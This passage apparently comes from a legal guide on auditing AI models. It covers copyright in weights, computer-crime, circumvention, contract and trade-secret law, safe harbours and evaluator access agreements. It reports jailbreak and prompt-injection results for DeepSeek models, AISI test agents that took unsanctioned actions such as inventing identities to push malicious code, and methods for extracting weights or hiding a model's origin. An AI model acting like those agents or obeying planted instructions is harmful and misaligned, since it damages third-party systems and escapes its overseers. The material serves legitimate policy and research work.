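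In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the German music rights society GEMA showed that OpenAI's models would produce song lyrics without any deceptive prompting. The Munich Regional Court found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed in the models", in the translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). It considered the details of how memorisation works irrelevant. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining covers copies made while assembling training data, but not the training of the model itself. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics or storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

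The London and Munich rulings differ in both approach and facts, although The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents them as directly contradictory. The London judge found that Stable Diffusion stored no copies of the works at issue, while the model in the Munich case reproduced lyrics on request. Even Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*, which sets out the English ruling's practical benefits for developers, limits them to models that do not store copies of the works. A model that reproduced entire songs could therefore still be an infringing copy in England.

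Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the Munich court's reasoning stretches "reproduction" too far and undermines the purpose of the EU's text and data mining exception. But the same court held to that reasoning on 31 July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno in a case about six compositions. The court found Suno liable for damages, as Rath (2026) reports in *Klage der Gema*. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), it compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly.

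Both 2025 rulings are under appeal. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that Getty was about to argue its case before the Court of Appeal. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the German case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question* reports that the appeal will probably focus on memorisation. The EU's top court may also give guidance. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that one of the court's advisers has suggested Google could be liable for infringing Gemini responses. A ruling about responses would not necessarily decide whether the weights are a copy.

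For an auditor in England, the High Court's ruling makes downloading a model reasonably safe if there is no sign that it stores protected works. A successful Getty appeal would matter more to people who download weights than to people who use the model through a website. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that Stable Diffusion's weights enter the UK only in the downloadable version, because the web version runs on servers abroad. An importer is liable for secondary infringement only if they knew, or had reason to believe, that the copy was infringing. An auditor who has extracted a photograph from the weights would find it hard to deny having reason to believe this.

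In Germany, an auditor who copies a model containing memorised lyrics may be reproducing them, and uploading a modified version makes another copy. The order against OpenAI does not bind the auditor, who might also be able to rely on a research exception. It still makes sense to keep as few copies as possible, run memorisation tests early and take legal advice before republishing a model that fails them. US courts have left more of these questions open. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge treated memorisation as a question of market harm and did not analyse whether the weights were themselves copies. Downloaded weights may also contain personal data, and a model licence cannot authorise its use either.

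### Testing whether one model derives from another

Open weights also let outsiders check where a model came from. Companies sometimes build on a competitor's model, which can be legitimate but affects what they must disclose. In July 2025, an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B.

The group measured the spread (standard deviation) of the weights in each layer's attention matrices, the parts of a language model that determine how words influence each other. It then correlated the two models' values from the first layer to the last. For example, if the standard deviations are 0.020, 0.022, 0.027 and 0.025 in one four-layer toy model and 0.041, 0.044, 0.055 and 0.050 in another, the correlation is above 0.99, though the second model's weights are about twice as spread out. The method can therefore compare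 models of different sizes. HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between Pangu and Qwen, and argued that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen by copying parts of it into a larger model and continuing to train it.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied building Pangu by further training another company's model and said it had followed the licence terms for the open-source code it used. A rebuttal on the project's GitHub page applied the same method to other pairs of models and reported correlations above 0.8 for pairs that included an older Chinese model, Baichuan 2.

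The correlation of 0.927 justified further investigation but did not establish copying. The rebuttal identifies the claim's main weakness, which is that the correlation means little until we know how often unrelated models score that high. Each profile reduces billions of weights to a few dozen numbers, and models with similar designs and training recipes may develop similar profiles independently. Searching many models for the closest match would also make a high score by chance more likely.

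*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), by Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, describes a better test. The order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary, because it depends on the random numbers a model starts with. If two models are independent, shuffling the units of one should not systematically change how closely their weights match. An auditor can make 999 shuffled copies of one model and compare each with the other model. If the two models are independent, the chance that the original matches better than every copy is one in 1,000, provided the test's assumptions about training hold. A developer can also shuffle the units to hide a model's origin, so the paper includes a second test designed to withstand such changes.

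Even a conclusive match would show only that the models share an origin. Working out who copied whom takes dates, training logs and intermediate versions, and getting the logs and intermediate versions requires outside-the-box access. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 14B under Apache 2.0, so Huawei could lawfully have built on it if it kept the required notices. Doing so would still have undermined Huawei's account of how it made Pangu.

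### Leaked weights

Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. Other people could then get the same files as the approved researchers, but without a licence. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies or download tools.

In January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral AI's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it and suggested, apparently in good humour, that the uploader consider giving credit. An owner's decision not to pursue a leak does not grant the public a licence. The uploader cannot grant one either by attaching an MIT label, because they hold no rights to license.

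Using leaked weights carries legal risk even if copyright turns out not to protect them, because trade secret law may still apply. If the owner has released a related model openly, an auditor should use that instead or ask the owner for access.

### Government testing of foreign models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). It downloaded the DeepSeek weights and ran them itself instead of using the company's service. Because DeepSeek had released those models under the MIT licence, CAISI needed neither the company's cooperation nor any special legal power, and a university could have done the same.

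DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. AI agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material the agents were working on. These results describe the downloaded models, and DeepSeek's own app might behave differently if it adds filters. CAISI is an agency of a government competing with China over AI, which makes independent replication more valuable, and anyone with enough computing power can attempt it on the same files.

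## Analysing a closed model without the owner's consent

An auditor studying a closed model without the owner's consent has fewer options than CAISI had with DeepSeek's published weights. The auditor can query the model and draw inferences from its answers, or examine a copy that the owner has shipped inside a product. Four bodies of law apply to these acts, and an act that complies with one may still break another. For example, opening a new account after a ban probably doesn't break the US law on circumvention, but it may be a computer crime and is almost certainly a breach of contract.

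### The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or who "exceeds authorized access", and obtains information by doing so. A company can also sue under the Act, usually by showing a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Before 2021, some courts held that using a computer for a forbidden purpose was enough to break the Act. On that reading, an auditor who ignored a website's terms of use could have committed a crime.

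The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was entitled to use only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because a person does that only by obtaining information from an area of the computer that is off limits to them, such as a particular file, folder or database. The majority compared the test to gates that are either up or down, meaning that a person either may or may not enter a given area, so Van Buren's motive was irrelevant.

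An auditor who uses an ordinary account to check whether a chatbot discriminates has authorized access, even if the owner's terms forbid that kind of testing. An auditor who discovers that the same account can open a folder of weights meant for staff is in a much weaker position. The Court expressly left open whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorized, or whether contracts and policies can too. The owner could therefore argue that its terms put the folder off limits, even though no technical barrier blocked access to it.

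In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied *Van Buren* to a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn had sent hiQ a letter telling it to stop. The court held that hiQ probably did not act "without authorization", because anyone could see the profiles without a password. This was only a preliminary ruling. LinkedIn later won on its contract claim, and hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000.

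Most closed models require an account, so *hiQ* is of limited help to an auditor. An earlier case from the same court, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), is closer to a banned auditor's situation. Power Ventures collected data from behind Facebook's login page with users' permission, and continued after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet addresses. The court held that Power Ventures acted without authorisation from the time it received the letter. An auditor runs a similar risk by opening a second account after the owner has closed the first and told them to stay away.

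Auditors increasingly use AI agents to do the querying. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on a user's behalf. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the security-research project disclose.io, the court reasoned that when a user directs an agent, the user is the one accessing the site. By that reasoning, an auditor who uses an agent does not shift responsibility to the company that made it. The ruling left Amazon's contract claims open.

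The legal position is less clear when an agent does something its user never asked for. According to the same issue of *Policy Pulse*, agents in cybersecurity tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute took unsanctioned actions against real systems in 10 of 122 runs. In one run, an agent invented identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The US Act requires access to be intentional, so an auditor could argue that they didn't intend the agent's access, but a court may be unsympathetic to someone who ran an agent without limits.

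Under a Justice Department policy adopted in May 2022, federal prosecutors should not bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, the researcher must be testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, design the work to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. Someone who finds a flaw in order to extort money from the owner doesn't qualify.

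The policy does not bind state prosecutors, foreign authorities or companies that sue. It also covers security research, whereas many audits look for discrimination, false statements or other harmful outputs. Showing that a stranger can download a model's weights is clearly security research, but showing that the model ranks women's CVs lower may not be.

### The UK Computer Misuse Act

Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control it and has no consent from anyone who is. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. A person can commit the offence without causing any damage, and the Act contains no defence for research in the public interest.

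In a 1999 extradition case, the House of Lords considered an American Express employee who could open any customer's account on her computer but had authority to open only the accounts assigned to her. It held that permission to see some data does not extend to other data of the same kind. A UK court may therefore look at what the owner told the auditor as well as what the computer let the auditor do. Permission to examine one version of a model may not cover the next version in the same directory.

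Reform of the Act has been slow. In February 2026, the opposition tabled a clause that would have required ministers to review the need for a research defence within 12 months of a cybersecurity bill becoming law (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). In May, the government announced that it would change the Act through its National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign, which had lobbied for a defence, called this "a genuine turning point", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

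Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than the safe harbour researchers had hoped for. *Policy Pulse* reported in June that the defence would cover only 300 of 69,600 researchers. The dispute seems to be partly about professional status, since The Record asked the National Cyber Security Centre how many of its own staff were chartered, and the agency declined to say. An academic who studies bias in language models is unlikely to be among the 300. The defence was still a proposal in mid-2026, so auditors should assume they do not have it.

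### Section 1201 and circumvention

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The measure must require information, a process or a treatment, applied with the copyright owner's authority, for access to the work. Circumventing it means avoiding, bypassing, deactivating or impairing it without that authority. A person can break this rule without infringing any copyright, and a court can award damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act.

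Suppose a company sells a smart speaker with an encrypted language model inside. An auditor who buys one and breaks the encryption has probably circumvented an access control, as long as the encryption protects a copyrighted work. It usually will, even if the model's weights have no copyright, because the encrypted package usually also contains ordinary software that does. If the encryption protected only weights, and weights have no copyright, breaking it might be lawful.

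The Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can grant three-year exemptions. One already covers good-faith security research on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer whose owner or operator has given permission. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023) describes a 2023 petition for another exemption, for research into bias in generative AI. Supporters then widened the request to "trustworthiness" research on any AI system, which would include work on discrimination, infringement and harmful outputs.

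#### The evidence for and against an exemption

Supporters mostly relied on evidence that researchers were afraid. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) recounts that more than 350 AI researchers and professionals signed an open letter about legal risk. One company banned a researcher who had claimed that its image generator readily produced copyrighted images, then banned the researcher's later accounts. It also changed its terms to warn users whose infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You". Researchers studying jailbreaks wrote that they had kept one experiment small because of rate limits and the risk of suspension.

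The Justice Department's computer crime section supported an exemption. It accepted that the existing exemption for security research might not cover research into bias and other harmful outputs. Senator Mark Warner also wrote in support, and asked that the exemption require clear signs of good faith.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024) records opponents' objections at a hearing on 17 April 2024. Steven Englund, representing the film, music, news and video game industries, said the proposed exemption was far broader than the examples given for it. He said AI is in so many products that the exemption could allow people to break the locks on games and streaming services. He also argued that rate limits share out scarce computing capacity. Morgan Reed, of a trade association for app developers, pointed out that a company cannot tell an unannounced tester from a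 malicious hacker, and asked whether supporters wanted to stop companies from blocking testers. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council replied that they did not, since companies would still be free to suspend any account under an exemption.

Geiger had described a researcher who circumvents an account suspension by opening another account with a new email address and credit card. David Taylor, representing the body that licenses DVD copy protection, doubted that this was circumvention. Taylor argued that the only way to circumvent a password was to guess it by brute force, and that section 1201 had nothing to do with breaches of terms of use. Geiger called the point about passwords a serious misunderstanding of the law.

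The Hacking Policy Council's wording might have given little help to someone without the owner's consent, even if the Librarian had adopted it in full. It covered only work on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer whose owner or operator had authorised the work. A researcher probing a company's servers uninvited would meet neither condition. The draft also stated that the exemption would be no defence under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

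#### The refusal in October 2024

The Librarian refused the exemption in a rule that took effect on 28 October 2024. Wilson, a Copyright Office official, explained in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* that a petitioner has to show that section 1201 itself is harming lawful work, or will do so within three years. The Office had reviewed the alleged harms and concluded that an exemption would not cure them. For example, an exemption would not reopen a researcher's account after a company had closed it. Wilson added that the Office was not passing judgment on the research.

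The Office also thought that three common techniques fell outside section 1201, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a group allied with the petition's supporters, sets out:

- using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection to get past a model's guardrails
- opening a new account after a ban or suspension
- getting round limits on how fast a user can send requests

Taylor's side had argued that much of this was not circumvention, and the Office largely agreed, which helped the researchers. The supporters had prepared for this result by telling the Office in August 2024 that, if these barriers didn't count as access controls, they would welcome a clear statement saying so. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to report security flaws, therefore called the outcome a partial victory in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*.

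The Office's opinion carries weight but does not bind a court. It helps white-box auditors least, because all three techniques involve querying a running service. Breaking the encryption on a file of weights remains risky, particularly for purposes other than security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes the same point about encryption in general.

Current exemptions run until October 2027, and the next review is already under way. In its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office says it intends to recommend renewing every exemption except the one for medical device repair. The security research exemption, for which *Policy Pulse* counted four renewal petitions, should therefore continue until October 2030. The Office has grouped the proposals for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must file their evidence by 7 December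 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due on 22 March. The deadline for proposing a new exemption passed on 24 August 2026, so any further proposals must wait for the following review.

### Terms that ban reverse engineering

Reverse engineering means working out how a finished product functions by studying it. Model extraction, which OpenAI's ban covers, means using a model's answers to reconstruct the model. An owner who sues for breach has to show that the auditor accepted the terms and then broke them. Acceptance is easy to show if the auditor ticked a box when opening the account, but it can be harder to show that the auditor did something the terms forbid. For example, an auditor who measures how often a model refuses requests from different groups has learned something about the model, but probably hasn't tried to discover its components.

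US courts have often enforced these bans. In *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld a ban on reverse engineering that came with a packaged program, although copyright law might have allowed the copying. In *Davidson v. Jung* (2005), another court enforced similar terms against volunteers who had built a substitute for a game company's online service. But in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the appeals court in New York held that copyright law overrode a website's contractual ban on copying its song lyrics. An auditor could try a similar argument, but the facts of *Bowers* and *Davidson* are closer to an auditor's situation.

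Damages for a breach may be small, because they compensate for loss and a careful test may cause very little. Publishing a method that lets competitors copy the model could cause a larger loss, and so lead to larger damages.

### Trade secrets

Liability under trade secret law depends on how someone obtained the information. In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 prohibits acquiring a secret by "improper means", such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation or breach of a duty of secrecy. The Act expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent discovery from improper means. If an auditor buys a device, takes it apart and works out the secret, the owner has no claim under the Act for that alone.

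The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 also treats reverse engineering as lawful in itself. It allows people to observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is publicly available, or one that they lawfully possess without a valid duty to limit what they learn. A contract can create such a duty, although other laws may restrict the contract. The wording leaves it unclear whether a contract can also do so for a publicly available product. The Directive also protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest, which could help an auditor who finds that an owner has hidden a dangerous fault, but is less likely to help someone who was merely curious about the architecture.

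Courts do not always treat a breach of contract as improper means. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California held that reverse engineering a program in breach of its licence was not, by itself, misappropriation. In the English case *Mars v Teknowledge* (1999), a company had decoded the encrypted software in another company's coin-sorting machines. The judge held that encryption did not put buyers under a duty of confidence, because the buyer of a machine is entitled to find out how it works. That reasoning would help someone who inspected encrypted weights on a device they owned, but it would not be a defence to a copyright or contract claim.

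#### When the secret comes out through the answers

An outsider can sometimes calculate part of a language model from its outputs. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 in queries. They also worked out the width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo (the number of values in each hidden layer) and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000. The researchers got OpenAI's approval before extracting the weights and deleted them afterwards.

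Without that approval, the researchers could have argued that they had only studied the answers of a public service. OpenAI could have cited *Compulife Software v. Newman* in reply. Compulife ran a website where anyone could get a life insurance quote. A competitor's contractor used a program to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days, enough to reconstruct a large part of Compulife's secret database. In 2020, the federal appeals court for Florida held that this could be improper means even though each quote was public, because nobody could have gathered so many by hand. It upheld a finding of liability in 2024.

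*Compulife* suggests that volume and method matter, even though an auditor's purpose is very different from that of a competitor who wants to sell the same product. Inferring a model's width from a few thousand answers looks like ordinary reverse engineering, but running millions of automated queries to rebuild its weights looks much more like what happened to Compulife. No court has decided where the limit lies for language models.

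### Does the EU Software Directive apply to weights?

Under the EU's Software Directive of 2009, a person with the right to use a copy of a computer program may observe, study and test how it works to find the ideas behind it, while doing things they are entitled to do, such as loading and running it. A contract term that removes this right is void. In *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012), the EU's top court held that a company could use its licensed copy to study a program even though the licence limited the purposes for which the company could run it. UK law contains the same right.

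The Directive separately allows decompilation, which means turning a program back into something close to its source code, when this is needed to make another program work with it. An auditor testing a model for deception could not rely on that rule, because the auditor is not trying to build a compatible product.

Nobody yet knows whether a file of weights is a "computer program" under the Directive. As with copyright, the doubt is that weights may be only data that a program works on. In *Sony v Datel* (2024), the EU's top court held that software which changed the values a video game kept in memory did not infringe copyright in the game, because the Directive protects a program's code and not the variables it uses while running. Those values are more like activations than weights, but the ruling makes it harder to treat every number a program uses as part of the program.

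If an owner claims copyright in weights by arguing that they are a program, buyers gain a right to study them that no contract can remove. Arguing that weights are only data preserves the ban on reverse engineering, but the owner then loses its simplest route to copyright. On either view, running a model on one's own device and recording its activations looks more like observing and testing than decompiling, so it is probably the safest form of white-box analysis under the Directive.

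The Directive does much less for someone who uses a model through an API, because they never receive a copy of the model. They could argue that the service gives them a right to use the copy on the owner's servers, but the text fits the buyer of a device much better.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects good-faith researchers from legal action if they meet stated conditions. The best-known proposal for AI comes from *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues. They asked companies to commit to both a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules for disclosing flaws. The technical one would protect the same researchers from losing their accounts, for example by letting universities vet researchers or by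 giving them a proper appeal.

Researchers need both commitments, because one protects them from lawsuits and the other from losing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues also argued that companies' own access programmes were no substitute, because a company can choose researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. Their proposal binds only companies that adopt it. It would protect people who query a model, but would not give anyone a right to see the weights.

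*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, addresses what happens after a researcher finds a flaw in an AI model. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes with safe harbours that cover more than security, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. A safe harbour from one company would not stop another from suing a researcher who also tested its model.

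Many companies promise not to sue people who report security flaws under their disclosure policies. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, these policies generally exclude non-security problems and flaws in the algorithm itself. A researcher who finds a way into a company's customer database may therefore have more protection than one who finds that its model gives dangerous medical advice. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have made separate commitments on outside evaluators.

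HackerOne published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026 to address this gap, building on a 2022 version for conventional software (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, and grant a limited waiver of conflicting terms of service. This protects researchers against contract claims and, because it supplies authorisation, against computer-crime claims too. But it covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so it does not bind a cloud provider, a customer whose data turns up in the test, or a competitor whose model has the same flaw.

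A statute could bind all of them, but how well it protects researchers depends on its drafting. In July 2026, Latvia's defence ministry proposed a legal right to look for vulnerabilities in the systems of essential services. *Policy Pulse* criticises the draft for basing protection on whether the system suffers harm, regardless of the researcher's intentions. A researcher who takes every reasonable precaution could lose protection because a fragile server crashed. The draft also leaves Latvia's criminal law unchanged, and the assurance that compliant research would not be an offence appears only in an explanatory note.

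### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

A public argument in October 2026 showed that people can disagree about permission even when a company has invited them to test it. Cathedral, a startup founded by former members of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting team, sells AI security tools to companies and government. Cathedral told Anthropic that its AI agents had reached some of Anthropic's internal business systems in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) and *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* (Fadilpašić, 2026) report that the agents got in through other companies' business software.

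*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives a fuller account based on the Washington Post's reporting. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report security flaws. It reached meeting notes, salary details and internal messages about advanced models. In a draft report, Cathedral presented this as a warning that weaknesses in ordinary office software can endanger the country's most sensitive technology. It said it had followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible.

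Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic account records. It said Cathedral had not reached model weights, the code of its AI systems, or customers' conversations with its models. By Anthropic's account, Cathedral spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to outside suppliers' tools. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules, failing to disclose everything it had done, and exaggerating the implications for national security.

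Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the Washington Post's invitation. According to 凤凰网, he thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His opinion supports Cathedral's view of the flaw, but it doesn't settle whether Cathedral had permission for everything it did to find it.

A bounty programme permits testing under set conditions. If a tester goes beyond them, the owner can argue that the permission no longer applied, which could make the test unauthorised access. Anthropic can permit tests of its own accounts and data, but not necessarily of a system that a supplier runs for many customers. Anthropic also says it looks for flaws in other companies' closed software only with appropriate authorisation.

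An auditor in Cathedral's position can avoid most of this argument by writing to the owner before moving to a different system and keeping a complete log of what the agents did. The log matters most when the two sides disagree about how much data the auditor saw.

### Five acts under the four bodies of law

The table assumes that the auditor has no special permission from the owner. It mainly covers US law and notes EU and UK differences where they change the answer. "Settled" means that a statute or court ruling gives a fairly clear answer. For leaked credentials, two US rulings conflict on what counts as circumvention. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a New York court held that using someone else's valid password does not bypass a technical measure, but in *Actuate v. IBM* (2010), a California court held that unauthorised use of a password can be circumvention.

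| Act | Computer crime | Circumvention | Contract | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model through an ordinary account | **Settled:** lawful while the account is open. **Unsettled:** new accounts after a ban | **Settled:** ordinary queries are lawful. **Unsettled:** jailbreaks, though the Copyright Office thinks section 1201 doesn't cover them | **Settled:** a breach if the terms forbid the test | **Settled:** ordinary answers reveal no secret |
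| Inferring properties of the model, such as its size, from its outputs | **Settled:** the same as querying | **Unsettled:** probably lawful if the auditor breaks no encryption | **Unsettled:** depends on how widely a court reads the ban on reverse engineering | **Unsettled:** probably lawful on a small scale |
| Extracting parameters through queries | **Unsettled:** the owner may argue that its terms closed the gate | **Unsettled:** weights may have no copyright, and rate limits probably don't count as access controls | **Settled:** a breach if the terms ban model extraction | **Unsettled:** reverse engineering is lawful, but *Compulife* may apply to mass collection |
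| Using leaked credentials to reach the owner's systems | **Settled:** unlawful | **Unsettled:** courts disagree | **Settled:** a breach if the person accepted terms against it; no contract claim against someone who accepted none | **Settled:** unlawful if it yields a secret |
| Inspecting weights stored on a purchased device | **Settled:** generally lawful on a device the auditor owns, if they stay off the owner's servers | **Settled:** lawful if nothing locks the file. **Unsettled:** breaking encryption, especially for purposes other than security | **Unsettled:** US courts often enforce bans; the EU Software Directive may make them void | **Settled:** lawful if the buyer has no duty to limit what they learn. **Unsettled:** whether a ban in the terms creates one |

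## Agreeing access with the owner

The owner's consent would make most of the doubtful acts in that table lawful. The contracts that set out such consent are rarely public, but that changed somewhat in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI made five agreements with embedded evaluators (outside auditors who work inside the owner's premises and systems) and several of the parties published their main terms.

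### The pledges of September 2026

Owners already worked with outside testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about capabilities and safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further and called for every frontier company to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they could check training and safety practices as well as finished models. He cited the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and pledged that Anthropic would give this access whatever its competitors did. Gyges (2026) quotes the pledge and then attacks it in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

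On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he made it after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

AI companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could meet that pledge, as worded, by letting one evaluator send queries to one model. An auditor who isn't a party to the Accord would also struggle to enforce it. In a negotiation, the Accord is mainly useful when an owner has signed it but refuses to talk at all.

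An offer of "employee-like" access is vague, because a recruiter and an engineer who trains models are both employees. The auditor should ask which employees the owner means.

### The five agreements

Anthropic's agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, came first. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied METR's team with equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic said which employees it had in mind. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that the team can use almost the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November with redactions by Anthropic.

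OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Goodfire, an interpretability company; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and METR. The fullest accounts of their terms are Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which reproduces much of OpenAI's text.

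| Agreement | Team and length | What the owner opened | Model internals | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR | Six people; ongoing | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment team | Only if that team's tools include them | Anthropic provides equipment and workspace; any fee is unclear |
| OpenAI with Apollo Research | Six people; four months | Selected models and training checkpoints, including unreleased ones; training data, test results, monitoring systems and some staff | Not listed | OpenAI provides tools and computing time; any fee is unclear |
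| OpenAI with Goodfire | Unclear | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Yes | Unclear |
| OpenAI with METR | Unclear | Outputs from checkpoints of one large training run, transcripts and monitoring records | Not listed | Unclear |
| OpenAI with Transluce | Team size unclear; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | Not listed | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |

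Only Goodfire's agreement expressly gives access to model internals. Under the published terms, METR and Transluce get outputs, reasoning traces and records from OpenAI, and Apollo Research gets training data as well. OpenAI's terms let METR "sample" checkpoints, which means running them and collecting their outputs. This is black-box access, but to models that outsiders would not normally see.

Goodfire is the one team with a clear right to read activations at OpenAI, but its work is the least like an independent audit because it is mainly meant to help OpenAI. OpenAI says its own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's assessments and will use them to make safety improvements, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

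### Criticism of OpenAI's pilots

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four teams seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to employee-like access. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI has plausibly met its commitment under the Accord but not Altman's pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He still welcomes the pilots because the partners are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

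OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

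The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with limited access, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI promised more in September. Anthropic had given METR much wider access a month earlier without waiting for standards.

For white-box work, though, employee-like access may matter less than the critics suggest. Access to a company's Slack helps an auditor judge whether the company follows its own rules. An auditor studying what a layer of the model encodes needs activations, which the owner could provide without granting Slack access. Whether the owner does so depends on the terms of the agreement.

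### Question and scope

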